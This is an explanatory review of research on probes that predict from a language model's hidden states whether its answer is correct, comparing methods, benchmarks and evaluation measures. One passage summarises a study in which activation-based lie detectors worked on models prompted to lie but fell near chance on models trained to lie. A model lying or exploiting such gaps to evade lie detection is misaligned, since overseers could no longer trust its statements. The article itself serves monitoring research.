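# Internal activation signals that predict whether a language model's answer is correct

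## Hidden states, probes and how a predictor of correctness is judged

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. It writes wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so a reader often cannot tell from the wording whether an answer is right. A fluent statement that is false or unsupported is usually called a hallucination. While the model processes a question and composes a reply, it also computes many numbers that the user never sees. Since about 2022, researchers have found that these numbers carry some information about whether the reply will be right, and they extract it with small classifiers called probes.

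With a dependable probe, whoever runs the model could decide for each query whether to show the answer, withhold it, or send the question to a person or a stronger model. Whether any existing probe is good enough for that depends a good deal on the measure of success, because the same probe can do well on some common measures and poorly on others.

### Hidden states and where to read them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's list using the lists of the tokens before it, so the numbers for the word "it" can depend on a noun ten words earlier. A hidden state is one token's list after a given layer. The model uses the last token's hidden state after the final layer to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks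 one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

A model produces many hidden states for each answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026), a single-author preprint, studied a model with 2.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is small by current standards. The model has 48 layers, each producing a hidden state of 2,048 numbers per token, and unlike most models it runs all the layers four times for every token. A hundred-token answer therefore produces more than 19,000 hidden states, and a researcher has to choose which to use. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared layers in two models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. Probes predicted correctness better than chance from the early layers on, and did best about 60 to 65 per cent of the way through the layers. On kinds of question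 that the probe had not been trained on, results worsened towards the last layers.

The choice of token determines when the prediction is available. At the last token of the question, the model has processed the whole query but written nothing, so a probe there could stop a bad answer before the model generates it. A probe can also be applied partway through the response, for instance to the first few dozen tokens of reasoning or at the boundary between the reasoning and the answer. A probe applied after the answer has the most information, because the text then includes the answer, but by that point the model has already generated the full response.

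It is easy to confuse forecasting an answer with checking one. Kirin at first cut each text at the line where the model announced its final answer and described the prediction as "strictly pre-answer". In a later audit of 1,557 answers, the correct conclusion already appeared above the cut in 56 per cent of them. A probe in that position may therefore be checking an answer the model has already written.

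### Building a probe

Researchers nearly always follow the same steps. They collect questions with known answers, let the model answer them, mark each answer right or wrong, store the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, and train a classifier to predict the mark from that hidden state. The language model stays frozen. Xi and colleagues did this with 10,000 training questions from TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions. A separate model, Qwen3-32B-Instruct, marked the answers, and the researchers checked 700 samples by hand. The code printed with *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) fits probes to the last token's hidden state layer by layer and keeps track of the best one.

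The commonest classifier is logistic regression. Write h for the hidden state, w for a list of weights of the same length, and b for a single number. The predicted probability that the answer is right is

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The product w·h multiplies each number in the hidden state by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function σ then maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe means choosing the w and b that make the marks in the training data as probable as possible. The probe is linear because it uses the hidden state only through a weighted sum.

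A cruder method needs no fitting at all. Average the hidden states of the right answers, average those of the wrong answers, and subtract:

w = μ(right) − μ(wrong).

This difference of means is a direction in the space of hidden states, and w·h measures how far a new state lies along it.

Suppose hidden states held only two numbers. Three right answers have the states (3, 1), (2, 3) and (4, 2), and three wrong ones have (1, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 1). The averages are (3, 2) and (1, 1), and subtracting the second from the first gives w = (2, 1). A new answer with the state (2, 2) scores 2×2 + 1×2 = 6. The point halfway between the two averages, (2, 1.5), scores 5.5, so the new answer is on the side of the right ones. Setting b = −5.5 and applying the sigmoid gives p = σ(0.5), or about 0.62.

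Logistic regression would find its own weights for the same six points. A straight line separates the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly, so larger weights always fit the marks better and no finite weights fit best. Practitioners prevent this by adding a penalty on large weights. The problem is worse at realistic sizes. Kirin's main probe takes in 24,576 numbers per answer, and one of its test sets contained only 45 wrong answers. A classifier with that many weights can memorise its training data, so only results on unseen questions count.

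A probe has to be tested on unseen questions, not just unseen answers. If a model answers one question four times and those answers are split between the training and test data, the probe can score well by recognising the question. Kirin reports that this kind of leak inflated results in an earlier paper. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) split their data by problem for the same reason in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*.

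The correctness labels can also be wrong. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Kirin allowed the model 224 tokens per answer and counted 60.6 per cent of the answers as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2 per cent of the answers that his software could parse were correct. A probe trained on the answers limited to 224 tokens would have learned mainly to predict which answers would be cut off.

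### Ranking and calibration

Most studies report a single number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. For example, suppose a probe gives three right answers scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong answers scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The right answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the exception being 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

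AUROC depends on which pairs of right and wrong answers are compared. If researchers pool the answers to all questions, a probe can do well by giving low scores to hard questions, whatever the model wrote. Xi and colleagues therefore also compared right and wrong answers to the same question. This within-question AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral-3-8B, and on every benchmark it was 0.07 to 0.24 lower than the pooled AUROC. The gap may not matter much when deciding whether to trust a single answer, because it is already useful to know that a question is too hard for the model. It matters a lot when picking the best of several answers to the same question, a task on which the probe did about as well as a majority vote.

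AUROC ignores the size of the scores and looks only at their order. In the two-number example, doubling both w and b leaves every answer in the same rank and the AUROC unchanged, but the new answer's probability rises from 0.62 to 0.73. Both cannot be right. Calibration is the property that settles it: of the answers rated 80 per cent likely to be right, 80 per cent should be right. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*, give the two usual measures. The expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts answers into bins by their predicted probability:

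ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy in bin m − average prediction in bin m|,

where n_m is the number of answers in bin m and N the total. The Brier score is the average of (p − c)², with c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It rewards calibration and ranking together. Someone who predicts one half every time earns 0.25, and lower is better for both measures.

Xi and colleagues used ECE to compare their probe with the confidence the model states when asked. The figures below are for Qwen3-14B, with a probe trained only on TriviaQA.

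| Benchmark | Share of answers correct | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.729 | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.267 | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 0.440 | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 0.066 | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The gap is wide in every row, but the last row needs careful reading. When only 6.6 per cent of answers are right, a predictor that gives every answer a zero probability of being correct has an ECE of 0.066. That is slightly better than the probe's, yet the predictor cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. Low calibration error is useful only if the predictor also ranks answers reasonably well.

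### Coverage and selective risk

An operator mostly cares about something else again: how many queries the system will answer, and how many of those answers will be wrong. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, set out the definitions for image classifiers, and work on language models has taken them over. Let g(x) be 1 if the system answers query x and 0 if it withholds the answer. Coverage is the average of g(x), the share of queries answered. Selective risk is the error rate among those answered:

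selective risk = average of [error(x) × g(x)] / coverage.

With a threshold of 0.5, the system releases three of the five scored answers, those at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, so coverage is 3/5 and selective risk is 1/3. Raising the threshold to 0.7 lowers coverage to 2/5 and selective risk to zero. The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold, and the area under it is a common summary.

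A high AUROC does not guarantee a low selective risk. Suppose two probes are each tested on 50 right and 50 wrong answers. Probe A ranks five wrong answers at the very top, probe B ranks five right answers at the very bottom, and both otherwise rank every right answer above every wrong one. Both have an AUROC of 0.9. With probe B, an operator can release 45 answers without error. With probe A, the lowest possible error rate is about 9 per cent, reached by releasing 55 answers, five of them wrong, and a stricter threshold raises that rate.

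The error rate among released answers also depends on what share of the model's answers are right, which AUROC does not take into account. Suppose a probe's threshold lets through 80 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones. If 900 of 1,000 answers are right, the system releases 720 right and 10 wrong, an error rate of 1.4 per cent. If the questions are harder and only 200 answers are right, the same probe and threshold release 160 right and 80 wrong, an error rate of 33 per cent.

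Some real scores behave like probe A. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested scores based on entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible outputs. With Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, these scores could not bring the error rate down to 15 per cent at any useful coverage, because some wrong answers were among the most confident. Adding a linear correctness probe lowered the minimum error rate they could reach. They warn that a strong AUROC does not imply reliable behaviour at strict thresholds. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method can guarantee a chosen error rate with high probability, but only if the labelled sample used to set the threshold comes from the same distribution as later queries, which may not be true once a model is deployed.

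### P(IK), an early predictor

The modern line of work goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022). They tried two ways of obtaining a probability of correctness, using models of up to 52 billion parameters. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true" when it is shown a proposed answer and asked whether it is true or false. P(IK), the probability that "I know", is meant to be predicted from the question alone.

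The training data for P(IK) came from 30 sampled answers to each question. If 20 were right, the question appeared 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". An extra output was added to the model, read at the last token of the question, and trained together with the entire model. P(IK) was therefore not a probe in the present sense, which leaves the model unchanged, but later probes predict the same target and read the model at the same point.

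On held-out TriviaQA questions, the 52-billion-parameter version reached an AUROC of 0.864 and was well calibrated. After training on trivia only, its AUROC was 0.928 on arithmetic, 0.687 on writing Python functions, 0.624 on GSM8K and 0.606 on LAMBADA, a test of completing a story. The arithmetic result shows the difference between ranking and calibration. Despite the high AUROC, the Brier score was 0.194, not far from the 0.25 of a constant guess. It fell to 0.042 when arithmetic questions were added to the training data.

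P(IK) also depended on what was in the prompt. For an obscure question about a state's rodeo hall of fame, it was 18 per cent, but it rose to 78 per cent when the researchers put the relevant Wikipedia article before the question.

Kadavath and colleagues considered the objection, still raised in this field, that the predictor might have learned only which questions are hard in general, and nothing about the particular model. To test this, they took two 12-billion-parameter models with different training data and looked at the questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's P(IK) averaged 0.463 on questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. Model B's averaged 0.477 on questions that only B got right and 0.409 on those that only A got right. The differences are small but in the hoped-for direction. Some of the signal was specific to the individual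 model, but general difficulty could well account for much of the rest.

### Simpler signals that a probe must beat

A probe needs labelled data and access to the model's internals, which companies that sell a model as a text-only service do not normally give. It should therefore predict correctness better than methods that need neither, or at least use less compute.

Of the alternatives to a probe, token probability takes the least compute. The model assigns a probability to every token it writes, and low values suggest uncertainty. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses a related measure on medical questions, the average entropy of the model's predictions over an answer of up to 20 tokens. Both measures can make a model look unsure of a correct answer when it has only split probability between two phrasings of that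 answer.

One can also ask the model how confident it is. *Hidden Error Awareness* has it answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Stated confidence tends to be too high, as the ECE table shows, and rescaling it may not be enough to make it a good predictor of correctness. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes earlier experiments on several models in which stated confidence was better at predicting whether the model would go on to give its answer or abstain than whether the answer was right.

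Agreement between samples is a stronger baseline. The operator asks the model the same question several times with some randomness and counts how often the answers match. The medical study draws three extra samples and compares them with the model's default answer. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning before measuring their spread. Each extra sample requires another run of the model, while a linear probe adds one weighted sum. If the samples are already available, a probe may add little. In Kirin's experiments, a probe on early reasoning did not measurably improve decisions about abstaining once the baseline included agreement among finished answers.

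The comparison that researchers most often leave out is with a classifier that sees only the text. Subhnil and colleagues ran it on Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters solving hard maths problems. Their probe, a small neural network over the hidden states of successive reasoning steps, reached an AUROC of 0.81 on both models. A classifier using eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model backtracks and where the final answer appears, reached 0.78 on the smaller model and 0.77 on the larger. The researchers had decided beforehand that only a lead of at least 0.05 would count as evidence that the probe used information in the hidden states, and neither lead was that large. A plain logistic regression on the same eleven features did worse, so using it as the baseline would have made the probe's lead look larger.

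Kirin's preprint shows how much the choice of baseline can change a conclusion. On a synthetic logic task, a probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probability. Kirin then generated 1,164 new questions and gave the baseline six facts about each, including the length of the prompt and the number of reasoning steps required. The baseline then scored 0.681 and the probe 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, but the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Question difficulty did not fully explain the probe's performance, because given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, it identified the right one 74 per cent of the time. But a simple word-frequency classifier on the same 48 tokens did so 75 per cent of the time.

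A probe that predicts correctness only as well as a text classifier can still be worth running if it takes little compute. But such a result weakens the claim that the model's internal activations contain information about correctness that its visible output lacks.

### Errors, uncertainty and lies

When people say a model "knows" it is wrong, they conflate different things that a classifier might predict, including whether the answer is correct and whether the model is uncertain. Correctness is a fact about the world, and its label comes from a reference answer or a grader. Uncertainty depends only on how the model spreads probability over possible answers, so researchers can measure it without knowing the right answer. Correctness and certainty often don't match. A lucky guess is uncertain but right, and a model that has learned a popular misconception will give the same wrong answer every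 time. Phillips and colleagues found many such confident errors in Qwen3 4B, where wrong answers had a semantic entropy of zero, as did right ones. Across their four models, the rank correlation between semantic entropy and the correctness probe's score was only 0.34 to 0.54.

The remaining target is whether the model is saying something it internally represents as false. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, June 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, defines lying as making a false statement while believing it false. It found that detectors based on activations or token probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81–0.85 on models prompted to lie, but 0.50–0.65 on models trained to lie.

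Under that definition, an honest mistake is not a lie, and most hallucinations are presumably honest mistakes. A probe trained on right and wrong answers therefore has no particular reason to learn what distinguishes a lie, so a high predicted probability of correctness does not show that the model is being sincere. Labels for lying are also much harder to get. An answer can be marked wrong by comparing it with the right one, but marking it as a lie requires evidence of what the model believed. A probe cannot easily supply that evidence because, as *Not One Belief* cautions, it can learn the task from its training labels without revealing what the hidden states encode.

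## Classifiers that read the finished answer, and what repeat tests left standing

Most work on classifiers that read the finished answer builds on a 2023 paper by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. Its experiments used true and false sentences that the models mostly had not written, so despite the title, nothing in the data amounts to a lie.

### SAPLMA and its true–false sentences

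Azaria and Mitchell collected sentences on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For the first five, they took true statements from reliable sources and made false ones by swapping in a random value, such as 34 for hydrogen's atomic number. ChatGPT wrote the scientific facts, true and false, and two people checked them.

They then ran each sentence through a language model, stored the last token's hidden state, and trained a classifier on these states to tell true sentences from false ones. The classifier, SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction based on Language Model Activations), is a small neural network rather than a linear probe, with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units and a sigmoid output. To stop it from just learning a topic, they trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth.

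On Llama 2-7b, average accuracy was 83 per cent at the best of the five layers tested, the 16th of 32, and ranged from 69 per cent on elements to 92 per cent on cities. On OPT-6.7b, an older model, the best average was 71 per cent. When asked directly whether a sentence was true, the models were right between 54 and 56 per cent of the time. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) retrained the classifier 20 times per layer and reproduced the best average for both models to within a fraction of a percentage point.

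In a smaller test that was closer to real use, OPT-6.7b continued a true statement with a sentence of its own. Three people judged the results, leaving 245 usable sentences. SAPLMA's AUROC on them was 0.76 at the 28th layer, but with the usual cut-off of 0.5 it classified only 64 per cent correctly. Choosing the cut-off on held-out data raised that to 71 per cent, and the chosen cut-off averaged 0.88. So the scores still ranked the sentences fairly well but could not be read as probabilities. The best layer also changed, and the middle layers, which did well on the template sentences, did worst on the generated ones.

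Levinstein and Herrmann also found that SAPLMA, which Azaria and Mitchell had trained only on affirmative sentences, failed on negated ones, as Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) recount in *Truth is Universal*. A classifier that had learned to detect truth should cope with the word "not". SAPLMA may instead have learned, at least in part, how well the words of a sentence go together, which would explain why negation misled it.

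### The tokens that state the answer

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, studied which token a probe should read in answers that models had generated themselves. Suppose a model replies to a question about Connecticut with "The capital is Hartford, which lies on the Connecticut River." The last token is a full stop, but the tokens that state the answer are those in "Hartford", because replacing them would change whether the reply is right. Probes that read the tokens stating the answer detected errors better than probes that read the end of the question or the end of the reply. However, software has to find those tokens first, and in free text that usually takes another call to a language model.

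Their probes generally lost much of their advantage when tested on a different dataset from the one used for training. Where they kept some, a score based on token probabilities often did about as well, so the signal that transferred was largely available from the output. Servedio and colleagues interpret this as evidence that models encode factuality differently for different tasks, with no universal signal for a probe to find.

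Orgad and colleagues also sampled many answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. On questions where the model nearly always gave a wrong answer and occasionally the right one, the probe picked the right answer more often than the model's default output or a majority vote did. The hidden states therefore contained some information that pointed to the right answer even though the model rarely wrote it.

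In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) used this observation to define a model's knowledge of a question, K. They score each candidate answer, and K is the within-question AUROC of those scores, as described in the previous section.

The score can come from the model's output, such as the probability it assigns to the answer's tokens, or from a probe on its hidden states. The first measures external knowledge, and the second measures internal knowledge. The model has hidden knowledge of a question when its internal K exceeds its external K.

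The researchers applied this to about 1,700 questions, with 1,000 sampled answers to each, on three open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Internal knowledge exceeded external knowledge by a relative 40 per cent on average. For some questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

The comparison is a little uneven, because the probe was trained on labelled answers and the token probabilities were not. Some of the 40 per cent may reflect what the probe learned from those labels about that kind of question. An operator also gains nothing from a right answer that the model never writes. The finding matters more for the idea behind these classifiers, because an answer's low output probability does not rule out a signal in the hidden states that favours it.

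### More realistic falsehoods

Servedio and colleagues thought SAPLMA's sentences were too easy because language models don't make mistakes like "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34," so they built two harder sets.

For the first set, the researchers kept the templates but used the model to choose the false values. They filled in each sentence with every possible value and computed its perplexity, which is low when the model assigns the text high probability. They kept a fact only if the true sentence was among the lowest tenth, which they took as a sign that the model had been exposed to the fact. They then drew the false value from candidates whose perplexity was less than 1.1 times that of the true sentence, so the model assigns the false sentences about the same probability as the true ones.

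SAPLMA lost some accuracy but kept most of its lead over guessing. On Llama 2-7b, at the 16th layer, a classifier trained on the original sentences scored 74 per cent on the new ones, and one trained on the new sentences scored 77, compared with 83 on the original sentences for the same five topics. The loss was worst on animals, where the classifier trained on the original sentences fell from 78 to 58 per cent. Implausible falsehoods therefore don't fully explain Azaria and Mitchell's result, because the classifier could still separate true sentences from false ones when plausibility no longer distinguished them.

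SAPLMA did worse on the second set. Llama 2-7b and OPT-6.7b answered TriviaQA questions ten times each, GPT-4o mini marked the answers, and the researchers kept only questions that a model got right about half the time. When trained and tested on these answers, SAPLMA averaged 59 per cent on Llama 2-7b and 58 per cent on OPT-6.7b at the best layers, where guessing gives roughly 50, and tuning the cut-off did not help.

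Servedio and colleagues tested the probes only on questions with an even split of right and wrong answers. These are the questions on which the model wavers most, and a probe gains nothing there from recognising that a question is hard. It has to separate right from wrong answers to the same question, and Xi and colleagues later found probes weak at this in newer models too. The test provides much less evidence about how probes perform on a mix of easy and hard queries, so it doesn't fully support Servedio and colleagues' conclusion that the probes are inadequate for real-world use.

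### A control that looks only at the wording

By 2026 dozens of detectors had followed SAPLMA, many with reported AUROCs above 0.9. Hussain and Kantarcioglu investigated how much of these high scores came from the benchmarks in *PARALLAX*, a May 2026 preprint. They tested 22 detectors on six datasets using Llama-3.3-70B. They ran only a handful of the detectors, on two of the datasets, with eleven other models as small as 3.8 billion parameters, so the headline figure of twelve models applies to only a few methods.

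They worried about benchmarks that supply the answers. HaluEval, for example, pairs each question with a correct answer and a hallucinated one written by ChatGPT. If the two kinds of answer differ in wording, a classifier can separate them without any information about what the model would have got wrong. Hussain and Kantarcioglu even put both answers in the prompt for the four datasets of this kind.

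Their control, called TxtEmb, does not use the language model. It turns each answer into a list of word counts, with rare words weighted more heavily, and measures the overlap between the hallucinated answer and the reference answer. TxtEmb reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a set of legal questions, 0.71 on medical ones and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions. Two of the detectors scored a perfect 1.00 on HaluEval, only 0.02 above TxtEmb.

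TxtEmb is a strange control, though, because it needs the reference answer, which no detector has in use. It shows that the label can be inferred from the wording if the reference answer is known, but not that any given probe relied on the wording. A classifier trained on the answer's text alone, like the one Subhnil and colleagues ran on mathematical reasoning, would have tested that directly. A second experiment in the preprint is more convincing. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's detector, DRIFT, scored 0.96 on HaluEval with the supplied answers, but 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers for the same dataset.

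DRIFT is a logistic regression on the differences between hidden states at four upper layers. The version of SAPLMA compared with it is a plain logistic regression on one layer, not the original three-layer network. Both averaged 0.88 over the twelve models on HaluBench, a set of questions from several domains that the researchers class as freely generated. On TruthfulQA, DRIFT averaged 0.67 and SAPLMA 0.71. Detectors that need no correctness labels did far worse on HaluBench. With Llama-3.3-70B, most of them scored between 0.50 and 0.68, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe the established ones as near chance.

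That gap is real but smaller than it looks. Hussain and Kantarcioglu say the text control is at chance on freely generated answers, but their results table gives TxtEmb 0.77 on HaluBench, so the supervised probes lead it by about 0.14 rather than 0.4. Three of the label-free detectors reached 0.67, which is weak but better than chance. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also reimplemented several of the competing methods themselves, while proposing one of the two winners, DRIFT. To their credit, they report that a simpler version of DRIFT, which just joins the layers' hidden states end to end, did slightly better on average on both datasets.

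A month later, *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reported AUROCs of 0.904 to 1.000 for linear probes on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models were quantised to four bits per weight to fit on a consumer graphics card, and the signal was still readable after this compression. But the answers again came from the benchmarks, at most 400 per dataset, and the study has no text-only control.

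| Dataset | Linear probe, three quantised models | TxtEmb |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.997–0.998 | 0.98 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.904–0.915 | 0.69 |
| FEVER (claims checked against Wikipedia) | 0.921–0.960 | not measured |
| Synthetic facts | 0.998–1.000 | not measured |

On HaluEval, the probe adds almost no information beyond what the wording provides. Another of Aiersilan's measurements is consistent with this. A score based only on how widely the first layer spreads its attention over the text reached 0.87 to 0.94 there. He attributes this to attention concentrating on the evidence passage when the passage supports the answer. But the first layer has barely begun to combine words, so a difference in length or phrasing seems at least as likely an explanation.

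Overlap between the training and test data can explain the perfect scores on synthetic facts. The generator writes one true and one false item for each of 78 facts, which makes 156 items, but the dataset holds 400. Facts must therefore recur, and a random split will put some of them in both the training and the test data.

TruthfulQA is where the probe has a real lead over the control, but also where the two studies' results are hardest to reconcile. On Llama-3.1-8B, Aiersilan's linear probe scored 0.914, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu's SAPLMA scored 0.656. The studies present the answers differently, and neither study explains a gap of that size.

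Methods based on repeated sampling scored 0.54 or below in Aiersilan's tests. He explains that they measure how much the model's own answers vary, while the labels apply to answers someone else wrote. The same mismatch affects the sampling methods in *PARALLAX* wherever the dataset supplied the answer, so their poor scores there are weak evidence against them. These methods include semantic entropy, which a later section covers.

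### The dispute over RAGTruth

In retrieval-augmented generation, software fetches documents relevant to a query and the model answers from them. The RAGTruth dataset contains nearly 18,000 responses that six models from 2023 produced this way. Human annotators marked the passages that the documents do not support, and these count as hallucinations even if they are true.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that all 22 detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, and they call the benchmark unsolved for methods that read activations. In *Grounding Probes* (October 2026), Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski report 0.894 on the same benchmark.

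Their probe reads the hidden states of a second model, the observer, whereas every earlier probe needed those of the model that wrote the response. The observer receives the documents, the question and the response, and generates no text. They average its hidden states over the response tokens at one middle layer, compress the result to 512 numbers, and fit a logistic regression. Because the observer needs only text, the method also works on responses from closed commercial services.

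| | *PARALLAX* | *Grounding Probes* |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 500 in total, about 400 for training | 15,090 for training, 2,700 for testing |
| Labels | expert annotation | expert annotation, any unsupported passage counts |
| Model whose states the probe reads | Llama-3.3-70B, four-bit | Qwen2.5 3B, 7B and 14B; Llama 3.1 8B |
| Hidden states | SAPLMA: last token, one layer; DRIFT: average over the response, four upper layers | average over the response, one middle layer |
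| Numbers per response | SAPLMA 8,192; DRIFT 49,164 | 512 after compression |
| AUROC | SAPLMA 0.46; DRIFT 0.47 | 0.879 to 0.894 |

Using an observer model probably does not explain the difference in results. Hussain and Kantarcioglu do not name the model that wrote their 500 responses. If these were the responses that come with RAGTruth, as the expert labels suggest, then Llama-3.3-70B was also an observer, reading text written by other models. Probes on the generating model's own states had also already done well on RAGTruth, which makes the near-chance result the exception. Rathmayr and colleagues list earlier published results of 0.803 for SAPLMA, 0.809 for semantic entropy probes and up to 0.857 for newer methods, each measured on the output of individual generators.

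The labels do not differ enough to explain it either, since both groups started from the same kind of annotation. The remaining possible explanations are the amount of training data and how the classifiers used it. Rathmayr and colleagues ran enough variations to estimate roughly how much each matters. With 5,000 training responses and a single token near the end of the response, their probes scored 0.63 to 0.70. Averaging over the response instead gave 0.73 to 0.80. With all 15,090 responses but no compression and only a default penalty on large weights, the probes memorised their training data almost perfectly and scored 0.79 to 0.85 on the test set. So a classifier with thousands of inputs that reads one token and is trained on 400 examples could plausibly score not far above chance.

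That explanation fits SAPLMA better than DRIFT, which does average over the response. It also does not fully explain a score as low as 0.47, because the only variation that came near it was a probe that read the prompt before the response began. Test-set noise cannot explain the rest of the gap. If the test set was the held-out fifth of 500 responses, noise would move an uninformative score about 0.12 either side of 0.5, far too little to bring a true value near 0.89 down to 0.47.

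The *PARALLAX* experiments may also contain an error. The preprint's results table for RAGTruth gives 0.78 for a detector based on how much activations vary between samples and 0.39 for another called PRISM, both outside the range the preprint claims for every method. DRIFT's score on the medical dataset is 0.55 in one table, 0.89 in another and 0.40 in a third. Nobody seems to have trained the Grounding Probe on 400 responses, or DRIFT on 15,090. Either experiment would take an afternoon and would probably settle the matter. Until then, small training sets and unrestrained classifiers look like the larger part of the explanation, and the claim that activations carry no signal on RAGTruth looks wrong.

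The figure of 0.894 should also be discounted somewhat, because a probe can raise its score in a pooled test merely by recognising the kind of response. The share of responses with unsupported content runs from 9 per cent for GPT-4 to 56 per cent for Mistral-7B, and from 18 to 64 per cent across the three kinds of task. Rathmayr and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.859 averaged over tasks, 0.857 averaged over generators, and 0.811 on GPT-4's responses alone, which are still good scores. They also checked the effect of length, which by itself gives an AUROC of 0.664. Comparing only responses of similar length lowered the probe's score by just 0.013.

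LettuceDetect, a text classifier trained on the same annotations to mark unsupported passages, scored 0.864 on the same test set without a probe. The probe on the observer's hidden states scored 0.03 higher. Averaging the two scores gives 0.924, so the two methods catch partly different errors. Asking the observer in a prompt whether the response was supported gave only 0.42 to 0.73, depending on the model, but this test used a single untuned prompt.

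An observer sees only text, so its success cannot show whether the model that wrote the response had internal signs of its own error. A Grounding Probe in effect compares a response with its sources, and it uses hidden states because they are a good place to read the result. That may be all an operator needs. Without the sources, the observer must rely on its own knowledge. Probes that Rathmayr and colleagues trained on question-answering data without source documents scored between 0.64 and 0.72 on RAGTruth.

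An operator would also have to choose a new cut-off for the score, using labelled examples of their own system's output. The default cut-off of 0.5 gave an F1 of 0.40 on the two GPT generators, where about one response in ten contains unsupported content. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of bad responses that get flagged, and 1 is perfect. This result is closer to what an operator would face than the pooled result is, because good modern generators rarely make errors.

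### A shift in the mean

Most of the 22 detectors in *PARALLAX* are more complicated than logistic regression. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (August 2026) asked whether the added complexity helps. They broke the signal down into parts, using Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA and two sets of dialogues, with answers supplied by the benchmarks.

The main part is the difference of means from the previous section. Scoring each answer by how far it lies along this single direction gave an AUROC of 0.834, averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset. Logistic regression on the full hidden state, with a strong penalty on large weights, gave 0.952. Removing the direction from the data reduced detection to 0.499.

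The paper uses its boldest wording for that last number, which is the least informative of the three. For a linear probe, the collapse is almost mathematically certain. In the example with two-number hidden states, the averages were (3, 2) and (1, 1), and the direction between them was (2, 1). Removing that direction leaves only the one at right angles to it, (−1, 2), and both averages score exactly 1 along it. Logistic regression finds its weights by moving away from zero in whatever direction separates the averages. If the averages coincide, zero is already the best choice, and the probe gives every answer the same score. This would happen to any linear probe, no matter how much signal remained.

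One subtraction, with no fitting, recovers most of what a probe can detect in this setting, even though the resulting direction accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation in the hidden states. Lee and colleagues attribute about 73 per cent of the remaining 0.118 to taking account of how the thousands of other numbers in the hidden states vary together. They base this on shrinkage linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for estimating such variation from limited data, which reached 0.920.

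Curved decision boundaries barely improved prediction. A neural network on the same hidden states scored within 0.002 of logistic regression in all nine combinations, and none of twelve more elaborate designs beat it. The paper's own method, which averages the predictions of probes at five layers, gained 0.002, and the paper presents it mainly as a way to avoid choosing a layer.

The same caution applies to these scores as to Aiersilan's. The answers were supplied to the model, and the main analysis checks for the effect of length but not of wording in general. TruthfulQA contributed 4,135 answers to 817 questions, about five each, and many of them have nearly the same meaning. Unless the folds kept all the answers to a question together, the probe may have been trained on a close paraphrase of a test answer. This should affect the ranking of simple against complex methods less than the absolute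 scores, since every method had the same advantage.

It also agrees with results from elsewhere. In DRIFT, using the differences between layers did not beat concatenating the layers. On RAGTruth, Rathmayr and colleagues got 0.886 to 0.900 from logistic regression on the uncompressed hidden state after tuning the penalty on large weights, slightly better than their compressed version. Anyone proposing a more complex detector should show that it beats logistic regression with a properly tuned penalty on the same hidden states. Many published gains may have come from comparison with a probe whose penalty was not tuned.

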